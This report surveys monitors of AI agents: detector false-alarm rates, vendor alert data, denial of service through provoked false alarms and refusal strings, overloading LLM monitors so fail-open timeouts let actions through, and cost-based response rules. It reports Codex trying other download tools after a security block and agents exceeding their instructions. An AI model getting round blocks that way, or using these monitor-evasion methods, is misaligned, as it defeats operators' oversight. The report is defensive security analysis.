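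False alarms also rose: when every tool was unfamiliar, the sequence detector flagged 73.7% of normal sessions, up from 4.5%. It represented each unfamiliar tool by a placeholder that was absent from its training data, which moved normal sessions' scores closer to those of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed this by replacing 20% of tool names with the placeholder during training. The false positive rate then stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, and AUROC fell only to 0.794.

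Thresholds could fail even without a placeholder. A detector that converted each step's text into an embedding still ranked sessions well in a type of work absent from its training data. But in three types of work, its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6%, and in the other two, it found only 34.5% and 62.0% of the attacks. An operator therefore has to check a detector's threshold on local traffic, even if the detector did well elsewhere.

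#### A second benchmark

The final test used AgentDojo, which Shavit also used. The data contained 2,294 hijacked sessions and 392 normal ones, recorded from five language models. Every detector trained on AgentDrift ranked these sessions no better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520.

The same types of detector could learn AgentDojo, scoring 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on some of its tasks and tested on others. The text detector scored highest, but five fixed phrases used by the attacks occurred in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no normal one. The detector could score well by recognising those phrases without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

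The researchers also tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released as part of a security package for agents. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action serves a goal that the user did not set. AlignmentCheck does not read tool responses and was not trained on either collection. It ranked AgentDojo sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.930 using the open model Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 using Claude Sonnet 5.5.

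Its alarms were less useful. The table gives the results of its standard rule, which flags a session if any action looks wrong:

| Model | Test data | Hijacked sessions flagged | Normal sessions flagged | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
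| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

The best figure, 32.0%, has a wide 95% confidence interval (20.3% to 59.1%) because AgentDojo has few normal sessions. The AgentDojo results may also overstate the monitor's performance, since Meta had evaluated its instructions on the same tasks.

AlignmentCheck is closer to Shavit's check against the user's request than to a behavioural baseline. The other detectors were trained on labelled attacks, so the study did not test a baseline learned from one agent's normal work. Such a baseline would at least reflect its own agent's tools, but its precision follows the same formula. Attacks may also be rarer in practice than the 2% rate in these tables, in which case the tables overstate the detectors' precision. The researchers chose a range of 1% to 10% partly because their test sets were too small for lower rates.

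### A model trained mostly on attacks

Training data can also bias a monitor towards raising alarms. The detector that mistook a routine report for data theft comes from *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, which Ron Del Rosario published in December 2025. Del Rosario trained a language model on 80,851 examples and had it label traces as benign, suspicious or malicious. It labelled none of the 30 test traces benign. Of the 15 normal traces, it labelled 10 malicious and 5 suspicious, and of the 15 attacks, it labelled 9 malicious and 6 suspicious.

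The same model had answered 74% of multiple-choice security questions correctly, but knowing about attacks evidently did not help it recognise ordinary work. Del Rosario tried to correct the bias with new instructions, but the overall results did not change. The instructions explained that most business workflows are harmless and described a normal one, a database query followed by a PDF and an email to a manager, much like the report that the model had wrongly flagged.

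Del Rosario attributes the bias to training data that was about 90% focused on attacks. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the study's list of sources, which includes about 15,000 examples from collections on general helpfulness. The explanation may still be right, because ordinary agent workflows were scarce in the data.

With 15 normal traces, the 95% confidence interval for the share classified as malicious is about 38% to 88%. The result is also weak evidence about behavioural baselines, because this model did not learn from one agent's normal work. Del Rosario recommends using the model only to alert people, not to block automatically.

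### Coding agents and older security rules

Evidence from working systems comes mainly from security companies and concerns coding agents that set off rules written for human attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers one week of data from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the blocks linked to AI agents, counted by the number of computers affected. A browser automation tool triggered many of these blocks by decrypting the user's saved browser credentials to do its job.

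In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website with `certutil`, a Windows program for managing certificates that attackers often misuse for downloads. Sophos's software blocked the attempt. Codex tried several variations and then switched to a second Windows program, which the software also blocked. Trying one tool after another used to be a sign of a human intruder, but coding agents now do it routinely when a command fails.

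The security company Intezer reviewed 16.9 million alerts, of which about 73,000 were related to AI (Fishbein, 2026, *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*). The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Intezer classed 94.1% of the 73,000 as noise, 5.8% as genuine risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. None of those attacks was a compromise caused by a customer's own agent. The clearest examples were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies.

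For most of the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of alerts were harmless. Severity labels did not help much, because one rule at one customer produced 55% of all the alerts judged critical. A coding agent setting up its working environment caused them.

Whether the 5.8% were false alarms depends on what the operator wants to find. Many involved agents that users had allowed to run commands without asking permission. No attacker was present, but a security team might well want to know about them. Sophos similarly argues that some of its rules should keep blocking agents because the actions are dangerous whoever performs them.

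Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. Sophos sells the software whose rules it describes as working correctly, and Intezer, which sells automated alert investigation, benefits if customers believe they have too many alerts. A third vendor, CrowdStrike, reports a similar pattern. Its analysts received 2.5 times as many leads from agents' activity as from people's in early 2026, according to Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026).

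None of these figures is a false positive rate, because the companies counted alerts but not the normal sessions that raised no alerts. The low share of real attacks is still plausible. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

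These rules describe known attacks, so their errors are partly a reason to use baselines. A baseline learned from a coding agent's own history would soon include the agent's usual installer and commands. It might still flag Codex the first time Codex switched to an unfamiliar download tool.

### Reducing false alarms and the attacks this misses

#### Combining signals

An operator can raise an alarm only when two monitors both flag a session. Suppose each monitor detects 90% of hijacks and flags 1% of normal sessions, and their errors are independent. Both would then flag the same normal session only 0.01% of the time. In the example with 10,000 sessions, false alarms would fall from 100 to one and precision would rise from 8.3% to 89%. However, detection would fall to 81%, so the operator would miss about two hijacks instead of one.

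The benefit shrinks quickly if the monitors' false alarms overlap. If the second monitor also flags half of the first one's false alarms, 50 remain and precision is only 14%. Two baselines that count lookups will both flag the office manager. Raising an alarm when either monitor flags a session would detect 99% of hijacks if their errors were independent, but precision would fall to 4.7%.

Signals of different kinds are less likely to produce the same errors. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) trained monitors only on healthy runs and found that false alarms remained a burden. Dubey also added a check that recalculates an agent's stated total from the tool results and confirms that the agent made every required call. This check needs no baseline or threshold. The shop could similarly compare each refund with the price of the order, though that would not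 reveal stolen addresses.

#### Thresholds set by an alarm budget

The operator can instead decide how many false alarms its staff can handle and set the threshold accordingly. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes the aim as choosing the threshold *t* that detects the most attacks while keeping the false positive rate within a budget α:

maximise d(t) subject to f(t) ≤ α.

AUROC is a poor guide to this choice because it averages over thresholds the operator would never use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an operator can set the budget using only normal sessions, without knowing the base rate. Some monitors cannot meet a small budget. AlignmentCheck's standard rule gives only a yes or no, so an operator using it with Llama could not adjust a threshold to lower its 17.3% false positive rate on AgentDojo.

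A strict false-alarm budget leads to few extra missed attacks when attacks look very different from normal activity. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that flood a network with traffic. On one dataset, tightening the budget from 1% to 0.1% raised precision from 62% to 97.5%, assuming that 1% of connections were attacks. The detector still missed only 0.11% of attacks.

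Hijacked agents are harder to distinguish. For illustration, suppose the scores of normal and hijacked sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUROC of 0.879. For 10,000 sessions with 10 hijacks, the results would be:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Hijacks detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,998 | 7.9 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 100 | 2.5 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.8 | 7% |
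| 0.01% | 1 | 0.2 | 16% |

The first row is close to what Abbasi and colleagues measured for their detector with that AUROC. The later rows depend more on the assumed curves, but they show that a budget strict enough to make the alarms manageable could leave the monitor missing nearly every hijack. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar problem when they used 200 unlabelled sessions to reset the sequence detector's threshold for unfamiliar work. At a 2% attack rate, the detector then found only 12.3% to 27.3% of the attacks.

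Raising a threshold also does little if true and false alarms have similar scores. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitors and test data. Between 39.4% and 57.9% were false, and no threshold separated them from the true ones. These figures come from benchmarks, where unsafe sessions are far more common than in most services.

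#### Feedback from analysts

An operator can also use its staff's verdicts on past alarms to correct the monitor, as Nautilus Compass does. Sophos adjusted a rule more than five years old because agents formatted their commands in a way that previously only attackers did. But each exception can make attacks harder to detect. If the operator stops flagging a command when a coding agent runs it, someone who hijacks the agent can use the command unnoticed.

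Reviewing alarms also takes time, so it helps to examine the most informative ones first. Yan and colleagues built a system that puts likely false alarms at the front of the queue. It learns from unlabelled alarms and from alarm-free sessions that people have confirmed as safe. When reviewers could examine only 5% of alarms, the system found a third more false alarms than the best existing method of the same type. It changes the order of review without removing any alarms.

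Feedback from alarms can't reveal the attacks that a monitor misses, so staff also have to examine some sessions that raised no alarm or only a weak one. Schonberg (2026), in *Alert fatigue is costing you*, argues that ignoring weak alarms is dangerous and estimates that a typical organisation with 450,000 alerts a year overlooks about 50 real threats. The page is marketing for Intezer, and its percentages are inconsistent. For computers and other endpoints, it first gives nearly 2% as the share of confirmed incidents that began as low-severity alerts, and later as the share of low-severity alerts that were real incidents.

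Even if the estimate of 50 is correct, the organisation would expect to find only one threat in a random sample of 9,000 alerts. Checking that sample by hand would take 750 hours at five minutes per alert.

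## How blocking on deviation can cause a denial of service

An operator with more alarms than its staff can check may let software act on them. The simplest automatic response is a hard block, in which the software refuses a call or suspends the agent as soon as the score crosses the threshold. A false alarm, which would otherwise only take up an employee's time, then stops legitimate work until someone lifts the block. Outsiders who can set off the alarm on purpose can choose when the work stops. This would be a denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users.

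### From an odd ticket to an outage

An attacker could get the shop's support agent suspended with a single ticket. Suppose the monitor suspends the agent whenever a session's score passes 5. The attacker opens a ticket, lists twelve order numbers that resemble their own, and asks where the parcels are. The agent looks up all twelve, just as it would for an office manager. The orders belong to twelve different customers, so the session scores 11 and the monitor suspends the agent, leaving everyone else's tickets waiting.

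Each part of the system worked as designed. Outside content changed what the agent did, which pushed the score past the threshold and triggered a block that stopped legitimate work. The attacker only had to guess that bulk requests look unusual, and did not hijack the agent or break into the shop's systems. Hostile content can also act on the monitor, which often reads the same text as the agent, without changing the agent's behaviour.

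Account lockout has the same weakness. Many websites lock an account after, say, five wrong passwords. This stops an intruder from guessing, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock out its owner. The shop's block is worse, because one ticket locks out every customer and the attacker doesn't need to know any of their names. Websites can limit the harm by unlocking accounts after a few minutes, but a suspended agent is harder to release automatically because the software can't detect whether an attacker has hijacked it.

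The agent stays out of service until a person reviews the alarm. Suppose a review takes half an hour. With 160 tickets a day and a false positive rate of 1%, ordinary false alarms would suspend the agent 1.6 times a day, for 48 minutes in total. An attacker who sent a new ticket that triggered an alarm after each release could keep the agent out of service all day with 48 tickets. If reviews took two hours, 12 tickets would be enough. If nobody worked at weekends, a single such ticket at 6 p.m. on Friday would stop the agent until 9 a.m. on Monday, by which time about 420 tickets would be waiting.

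If the monitor had ended only the attacker's session, nobody else would have lost service. To deny service to others, an attacker needs either a block that extends beyond one session or a way to get hostile text into other people's sessions.

### Provoked false alarms

Zhang, Xiong and Mao, in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025; first version 2024), appear to have been the first to describe provoked false alarms as a way to deny people the use of a language model. They asked whether an attacker could make a safeguard reject harmless requests, whereas earlier research on attacks against safeguards had mostly examined how harmful requests could get past them.

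In their main experiments, the attacker adds a short piece of text to every request that a victim sends. The requests were harmless questions on general topics, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. One target was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. Anyone can download it, so an attacker can study its parameters. With that knowledge, about 30 characters of added text were enough to block over 97% of requests. Attackers who knew less did worse, especially against GPT-4o:

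| What the attacker could do | Safeguard | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Study the safeguard's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | Over 97% |
| Only send requests and see the replies | Llama Guard 3 | Up to 86.6% |
| Only send requests and see the replies | GPT-3.5 | Up to 52.7% |
| Only send requests and see the replies | GPT-4o | Up to 15.5% |
| Reuse text that worked on Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
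| Reuse text that worked on Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |

The attacker also needs considerable access to change other people's requests. They have to exploit a flaw in those people's software or trick them into installing a bad template, and a customer of the shop can do neither. Once the text was in place, though, the problem was hard to fix. Zhang and colleagues tried defences designed for other attacks, and these reduced the number of blocked requests. But the worst of them left the safeguard detecting fewer than 30% of unsafe requests while flagging more than 10% of harmless ones.

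*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack that does not require tampering with anyone's requests. The attacker places hostile text in material that agents read as they work, such as web pages and project files. One test used OpenHands, a coding agent that rates the risk of each of its own actions. In ordinary use, it rated none of them high-risk. After it read a poisoned project file, it gave medium and high ratings to legitimate actions, which a strict policy would block. The file stays in the project, so it also affects later sessions, including those of other developers.

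Attackers have provoked stops outside the laboratory too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test string that made Claude refuse to continue, so that developers could check how their software handled a refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that anyone could use the string to stop an application that passed outside text to Claude. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026) describes an agent whose scheduled sessions ended each time it fetched a Wikipedia discussion page. Someone had left the string there, which required no technical access.

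*[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String* reports that Claude kept refusing for as long as the string remained in the conversation history, so the effect could continue after the agent left the page. Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026. The refusals were not strictly false alarms, because the string existed to cause them, but the sequence was otherwise the same: a stranger edited a public page, which stopped somebody else's agent from working.

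### Overloaded monitors

A monitor that has to approve each action can also stop an agent by being slow. Zhou and colleagues studied language models used as monitors, which read the session so far, write an analysis and then allow or block the next action. They found text that made the monitors write 13 to 63 times as much as usual across eight models. The agent has to wait for the verdict, so the delay does harm even if the verdict is correct.

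The longest delay occurred in a system of cooperating agents, where one check took 730.8 seconds, 148 times its normal duration. Hostile text in a tool's output slowed the checks about tenfold on average, and hostile text in the agents' shared memory slowed them 3.3-fold. The monitor wrote 12.3 times as much as usual on healthcare tasks but only 1.3 times as much on legal ones.

Delays spread when agents share a monitor. In one arrangement, four worker agents had to wait their turn for the same monitor. When one worker received the hostile text, the group's throughput fell by 23.3%, and the other three waited between 113 and 146 seconds, even though the monitor had not flagged anything they did.

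In the paper, monitoring time for the coding agent rises from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes per task. These figures look calculated rather than measured, because 15 actions at 9.2 seconds each take 138 seconds, and multiplying that by 25.9, the average factor by which the analysis lengthened, gives just over 59 minutes. The evidence for that average is also unclear, because the paper describes 20 coding tasks but its summary counts only three for each type of poisoned file.

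Hostile text alone did not overload one monitor, which checks agents that operate a desktop computer. Its developers had trained it to give a brief analysis and a verdict. Zhou and colleagues could overload it only by also forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point, which someone who controls only a web page or a document can't normally do. The time per action then rose from 12.4 to 178.6 seconds.

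### When the monitor gives no verdict

Operators can limit delays by setting a deadline for each check, but they then have to decide what happens when a check misses it. A fail-open system lets the action through, so an attacker who can slow the monitor can get actions past it unchecked. A fail-closed system refuses the action, so the same attacker can stop legitimate work.

Zhou and colleagues tested both policies on a web-shopping agent. They built a small online shop and gave the agent ten tasks, such as searching for products, adding them to a basket and checking out. A monitor examined each action. Text on the site that was invisible to human visitors slowed the monitor down.

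| Condition | Tasks completed | Average monitoring time per step | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no deadline | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, action refused after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

The fail-closed policy refused 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The fail-open policy let the agent complete more tasks than it had without an attack. The researchers attribute this to the timeouts bypassing false alarms that the hostile text also caused. But in the checkout task, ten of the eleven checks timed out, and the agent submitted a payment without review.

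Ten tasks are too few to show how much either policy changes the completion rate. If the attack had made no difference, the gap between five and three completed tasks, or a larger one, would still occur by chance about 65% of the time. The 34 refused actions are stronger evidence of disruption. Some timings are also odd, since the average step under the fail-closed policy took longer than its 30-second deadline, and the condition without a deadline recorded five timeouts. The time column may include retries or other delays.

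The obvious fixes did not resolve the dilemma. A filter trained to recognise prompt injection assigned the hostile text almost no probability of being an attack. Capping the length of the monitor's analysis raised the same question as a deadline, because the monitor may reach the cap before giving a verdict. Zhou and colleagues also argue that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the hostile text more faithfully, but their results on this are mixed. In the web test, the delay was 27.6-fold for GPT-4o mini but only 6.9-fold for DeepSeek-R1, a model built for extended reasoning.

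Some products fail closed for only part of an agent's work. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has an automatic mode in which a second model checks many actions before they run. According to documentation from May 2026, if that model is overloaded, the software does not approve the actions that need a check. The agent can still read, search and edit files in its working directory, because those actions skip the check. If the conversation grows too long for the checking model, the software prompts the user to approve the action, or ends the run if it is unattended, because no user is there to respond.

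Attackers can also overload the people who approve actions. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) describe attackers who flood reviewers with requests, or who submit a risky request on a Friday so that its two-hour limit expires before anyone returns. They recommend refusing expired requests or sending them to another reviewer, and never approving them automatically. They identified these threats with help from a language model and an expert, and did not observe actual incidents.

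An employee who needs five minutes per request can handle 12 an hour. If 24 arrive each hour, 24 will be waiting after two hours, and from then on about half of all requests will reach the two-hour limit unread. Approving those automatically would let the attacker's requests through with the rest, while refusing them would turn away about half of the legitimate requests.

### Outages without an attacker

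An operator can cause the same kind of outage by accident, most easily by changing the agent without updating the baseline. Dang's test of Praetor with replaced tools is one example. At the same 24% failure rate, the shop's agent would fail on about 38 tickets a day. Abbasi and colleagues' sequence detector flagged 73.7% of normal sessions when every tool was unfamiliar. If the shop used that detector instead and suspended the agent at each flag, the agent would get through two tickets in a row only about 7% of the time.

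The operator's own configuration can have a similar effect. According to Anthropic's configuration guide for Claude Code, the automatic mode initially trusts only the working directory and the project's configured remote repositories, so it blocks routine operations, such as writing to a team's cloud storage, until someone lists the destination as trusted. This check assesses what an action does without using a behavioural baseline, but a baseline monitor would probably also react to the first use of a new storage service.

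There is little evidence of false blocks after a real upgrade. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that the safeguards on a newly released model intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests they caught were harmless. The figure seems to include justified interventions, so it is not a false positive rate. The safeguards also screen content rather than deviation from a behavioural baseline.

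A surge in demand can stop an agent whose behaviour has not changed. NabaOS's software halts an agent when its hourly calls exceed nine times its average. The shop's agent averages about 27 calls an hour, so 61 tickets in one hour would be enough to halt it. If a delivery company lost a lorry full of parcels, that many customers could easily write at once, and the agent would stop when they needed it. An attacker could also halt the agent deliberately by sending the same number of tickets.

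Restarting the agent can then cause another halt. After a nine-hour outage at ordinary demand, 60 tickets are waiting. If the agent clears them within an hour, along with the seven or so that arrive meanwhile, it makes about 267 calls and crosses the limit again. To prevent this, the shop would have to raise the limit temporarily or release the tickets slowly. Raising the limit gives a thief an opportunity, so an attacker might cause an outage partly to get the limit raised.

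### Applying the findings to behavioural baselines

Both Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues attacked safeguards that judge whether content or an action is safe. Neither study tested a detector that learns an agent's normal behaviour, so extending their findings to baselines is an inference. No published study seems to have tested directly whether outsiders can provoke false alarms from such a detector. Research on baselines usually considers attackers with other aims. For example, *Skynet* (2026), which presents a detector that learns from normal workflows, assumes an attacker who wants to steer the agents towards harmful actions.

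The inference that an attacker could provoke false alarms is quite strong. Abbasi and colleagues used hard negatives, which are harmless but unusual sessions, to show how often such sessions can set off a behavioural detector, though their detector had learned from labelled attacks. An attacker could imitate one of these sessions by making an odd request, without studying the detector's parameters. Their test with longer injections also showed that outside text can change a behavioural score, but the injections lowered the scores, and an attacker seeking an outage would have to raise them.

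Overloading is a less plausible threat to simple baselines. A monitor that counts lookups does the same small amount of work regardless of the text. At 2.2 milliseconds per call, Praetor could check about 450 calls a second, while the shop's agent makes 27 an hour. Detectors that use a language model, such as TraceAegis and TrajAD, are more vulnerable. TrajAD's checks require more computation when a session is very long, even if nobody has written text to slow them down.

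The evidence that blocking can cause accidental outages does not depend on inferences about attackers. The Praetor and sequence detector results come from monitors of agents' behaviour, and the NabaOS example follows directly from NabaOS's published rule.

### How much a block stops

The size of an outage depends on what the software blocks and for how long. The table shows the estimated effect of a two-hour block at the shop, during which about 13 tickets arrive. The estimates assume the agent pays a refund in about 40% of sessions and sends an email in nearly all of them.

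| What the software blocks | Tickets held up | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| One call | At most 1 | The agent may finish the job another way |
| One session | 1 | None |
| `issue_refund` in every session | About 5 | Customers with other questions still get replies |
| `send_email` in every session | About 13 | The agent can read tickets but not answer them |
| The whole agent | About 13 | None |
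| A database password shared with the website and warehouse | About 13 | Order pages and dispatch stop too |

Refusing one call often does little harm. *AGATE* (2026) tested a defence that tracks where the data in an agent's calls comes from. The defence refused at least one call in 6 of 11 harmless scenarios, mostly because the agent was legitimately reusing content. The paper notes that an agent may still complete its job after a refusal, so this is not a task failure rate.

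The effect of blocking a tool depends on how many tasks need it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a system that checks agents' calls against formally verified rules. In one configuration, agents could read data but not change it, and their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5% overall. In the telecommunications tasks, which seldom required changing data, the rate was almost the same, at 75.1% compared with 75.3%. A shop could estimate how disruptive blocking a tool would be by counting the past sessions that used it. For the support agent, blocking email would be nearly as disruptive as suspending the agent.

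Repeated blocks on single actions can halt an agent's work until a person steps in. According to Anthropic's documentation from September 2026, an agent can usually continue with other work when Claude Code's automatic mode blocks an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the mode pauses and a person has to approve the next action. If 1% of harmless actions caused independent false alarms, the agent would reach 20 blocks after about 2,000 actions and would very rarely have three in a row. But false alarms with a common cause, such as a poisoned file or a new tool, could easily lead to three consecutive blocks. The agent may also make matters worse by trying alternatives, as Codex did when Sophos's software blocked its downloads.

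When an unattended Claude Code run reaches these limits, it continues without the refused actions. That avoids a complete outage but can leave the job unfinished. Some refusals also last longer. When the checking model refuses a connection to a particular network address, the refusal normally applies until the user's next turn. An unattended run has no further turns, so the refusal applies until the run ends.

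Shared credentials cause the widest outages because they connect otherwise largely unrelated systems. If the shop's monitor responds to an alarm by revoking the agent's password for the order database, it also disconnects any other software that uses that password. The twelve order numbers in the attacker's ticket could then stop parcels from leaving the warehouse. Giving each agent its own credentials would confine the disconnection to that agent. But cooperating agents can still depend on each other's work, so suspending the one that reads incoming documents may leave all the others with nothing to do.

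A narrower block also gives less protection. If the shop blocks only further lookups, a hijacked agent can still email the records it has already collected. Immediate suspension may therefore be justified when one more action could do serious harm. Even without a single wide block, a system can gradually cause an outage if it reduces an agent's authority after each alarm.

Even blocking only individual sessions can cause an outage if hostile text reaches many of them. Suppose an attacker gets such text into a product review that the agent reads in a fifth of its sessions. If the monitor ends only those sessions, the shop still fails to answer 32 of its 160 tickets a day. Releasing or restarting the agent would not end the outage, because the agent would keep reading the review until someone found and removed it.

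## Choosing a response in proportion to the evidence and the stakes

A graded response gives an operator options between ignoring an alarm and blocking the agent. The operator reacts more severely when an attack is more likely or could do more harm.

### The available responses

The table shows the main options, using the shop's support agent as the example. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's calls do not affect real systems.

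| Response | What keeps working | What it can prevent | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | Everything | Nothing now, though it helps later investigation | Nothing to reverse |
| Inspect the session more closely | Everything | Harm that has not yet happened when the verdict arrives | Nothing to reverse |
| Limit the rate of calls | Ordinary sessions | Most of a large theft | Lift the limit |
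| Delay the action | Everything, but later | Harm that someone notices during the delay | Release the action |
| Ask a person to confirm | Whatever the person approves | Whatever the person recognises as harmful | Approve the action |
| Allow only reading | Looking up tickets and orders | Refunds, emails and changes to records | Restore the other tools |
| Move the agent to a sandbox | The agent's run, without real effects | All further effects on real systems | Repeat the work with real tools |
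| Suspend the agent | Nothing | All further actions | Restart the agent |

Several published frameworks order such responses by severity. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose four levels of containment for AI agents, which include replacing tools with read-only versions, isolating the agent with simulated tool responses and, last, terminating it. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) describes a sequence for agents in finance that starts with closer monitoring and proceeds to reduced authority, sandboxing and a controlled shutdown.

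*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds responses that act on what the agent has read or remembered. Software can freeze a suspect memory, stop the agent from retrieving it, or make the agent replan its task without it. If hostile text in a product review kept setting off alarms, hiding the review from the agent would restore service.

The operator can lift any restriction in the table, but lifting it does not undo the effects it has already had. A customer whose refund arrives two hours late loses little, but a delayed recall notice for a dangerous kettle may arrive too late to prevent an injury. Suspension can also destroy unfinished work if the software does not save it first.

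### The response with the lowest expected cost

One way to choose is to compare the average cost of each response over many similar alarms. Suppose a missed hijack costs the shop $1,000 and wrongly blocking a session costs $50. A human check costs $5 and catches 90% of hijacks. The action waits during the check, and the reviewer always approves legitimate work. If *p* is the probability that the flagged session is hijacked, the expected costs in dollars are:

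- allow: 1,000p
- check: 5 + 0.1 × 1,000p = 5 + 100p
- block: 50(1 − p)

Allowing a session is cheaper than checking it when 1,000p is less than 5 + 100p, or when *p* is below 0.56%. Checking is cheaper than blocking when 5 + 100p is less than 50 − 50p, or when *p* is below 30%. The shop should therefore allow sessions below about 0.6%, check those between 0.6% and 30%, and block the rest.

| Probability of a hijack | Allow | Check | Block |
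|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 | $5 | $50 |
| 8.3% | $83 | $13 | $46 |
| 50% | $500 | $55 | $25 |

The middle row is the alarm from the earlier example, in which about one flagged session in twelve (8%) was a real hijack. Checking the session is clearly best. If nobody is on duty to check it, the shop must either allow or block it, and blocking is cheaper when the probability of a hijack is above 4.8%. The shop should therefore block the session, even though it is probably legitimate.

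For any costs, let *M* be the cost of a missed hijack, *B* the cost of a wrongful block, *c* the cost of a check and *r* the share of hijacks that the check catches. The limits are

allow below c / (rM), and block above (B − c) / (B + (1 − r)M),

provided the second limit is higher than the first. If it is lower, checking is never the cheapest option.

An irreversible action lowers both limits because nobody can repair the damage afterwards, which raises *M*. The following table changes only that cost:

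| Action the agent is about to take | Cost of a missed hijack | Allow below | Block above | Best response at 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply for an employee to send | $50 | 11% | 82% | Allow |
| Email customers' details to an unfamiliar address | $1,000 | 0.6% | 30% | Check |
| Delete the only copy of the order database | $20,000 | 0.03% | 2.2% | Block |

Checking alarms is not good enough for the database because the reviewer misses a tenth of hijacks. If an alarm has an 8.3% chance of being a real hijack, those misses alone would cost an average of $166 per alarm, compared with $46 for blocking.

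*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole workflow. It adds up a cost for each decision the agent makes alone, a higher cost for each decision passed to a person, and a penalty for the agent's errors. An operator could use the total to estimate staffing needs before releasing an agent.

### Turning a score into a probability

The cost rule requires the probability that a session has been hijacked, which an anomaly score doesn't provide. The shop could estimate it by grouping past alarms by score and counting how many in each group turned out to be hijacks, but the estimates would be rough because hijacks are rare. If the shop reviewed 50 alarms with similar scores and found no hijacks, the true share could still be as high as about 6%, so the right response could be either to allow such sessions or to check them.

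A closer automated check can make the evidence clearer without using staff time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on the actions of the company's coding agent. The first stage is a fast filter that gives a yes-or-no verdict and is deliberately set to err towards flagging. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, reasoning before it decides.

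On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the second stage reduced the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of harmful actions missed from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions.

Suppose a second stage worked equally well on the shop's alarms. With the miss rates for data theft, it would uphold about five of the 100 false alarms in the earlier example and almost all of the nine true ones. About 65% of the upheld alarms would be hijacks, enough to justify blocking. Only 0.4% of the dismissed alarms would be hijacks, so the shop could allow those sessions. With the miss rates for the 52 real cases, that share would rise to about 1%, and the dismissed alarms would still deserve a human check.

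After a refusal, Anthropic's agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, so a false alarm usually results in one retry. This lowers *B* in the cost rule and makes blocking worthwhile at a lower probability.

### How four products respond

#### Grith

Grith, a proxy that examines an agent's operations, combines the results of several filters into one score. Its behavioural filter detects sudden bursts of activity, unfamiliar network destinations, new types of operation and unusual hours. According to *Behavioural anomaly*, part of Grith's documentation, each type of anomaly adds between 1 and 1.5 points, and together they add at most 3. The filter can't deny or queue a call by itself, but it can change the outcome when other filters have found something suspicious, such as access to a sensitive file.

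Grith's developers give false alarms as the reason. They call anomaly detection without known examples of attacks "the most false-positive-prone form of defense". For instance, an agent that switches from reading code to running tests may trigger the filter. The design makes it hard to cause an outage through odd behaviour alone, but it also lets through any attack whose only sign is odd behaviour.

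With its default settings, Grith's filter would do nothing for the shop, because it waits until a session has made 200 calls and the hijacked session made only 42.

#### Arbiter

Arbiter compares each tool call with the session's declared purpose. It classifies tools by name as reading, writing, deleting or administering, and uses keywords in the session's description to decide which of these to expect. According to *Drift Detection*, Arbiter logs a mismatch by default and lets the call proceed. Operators can set it to refuse such calls once they trust the classifications. Repeated flags also lower an agent's trust level.

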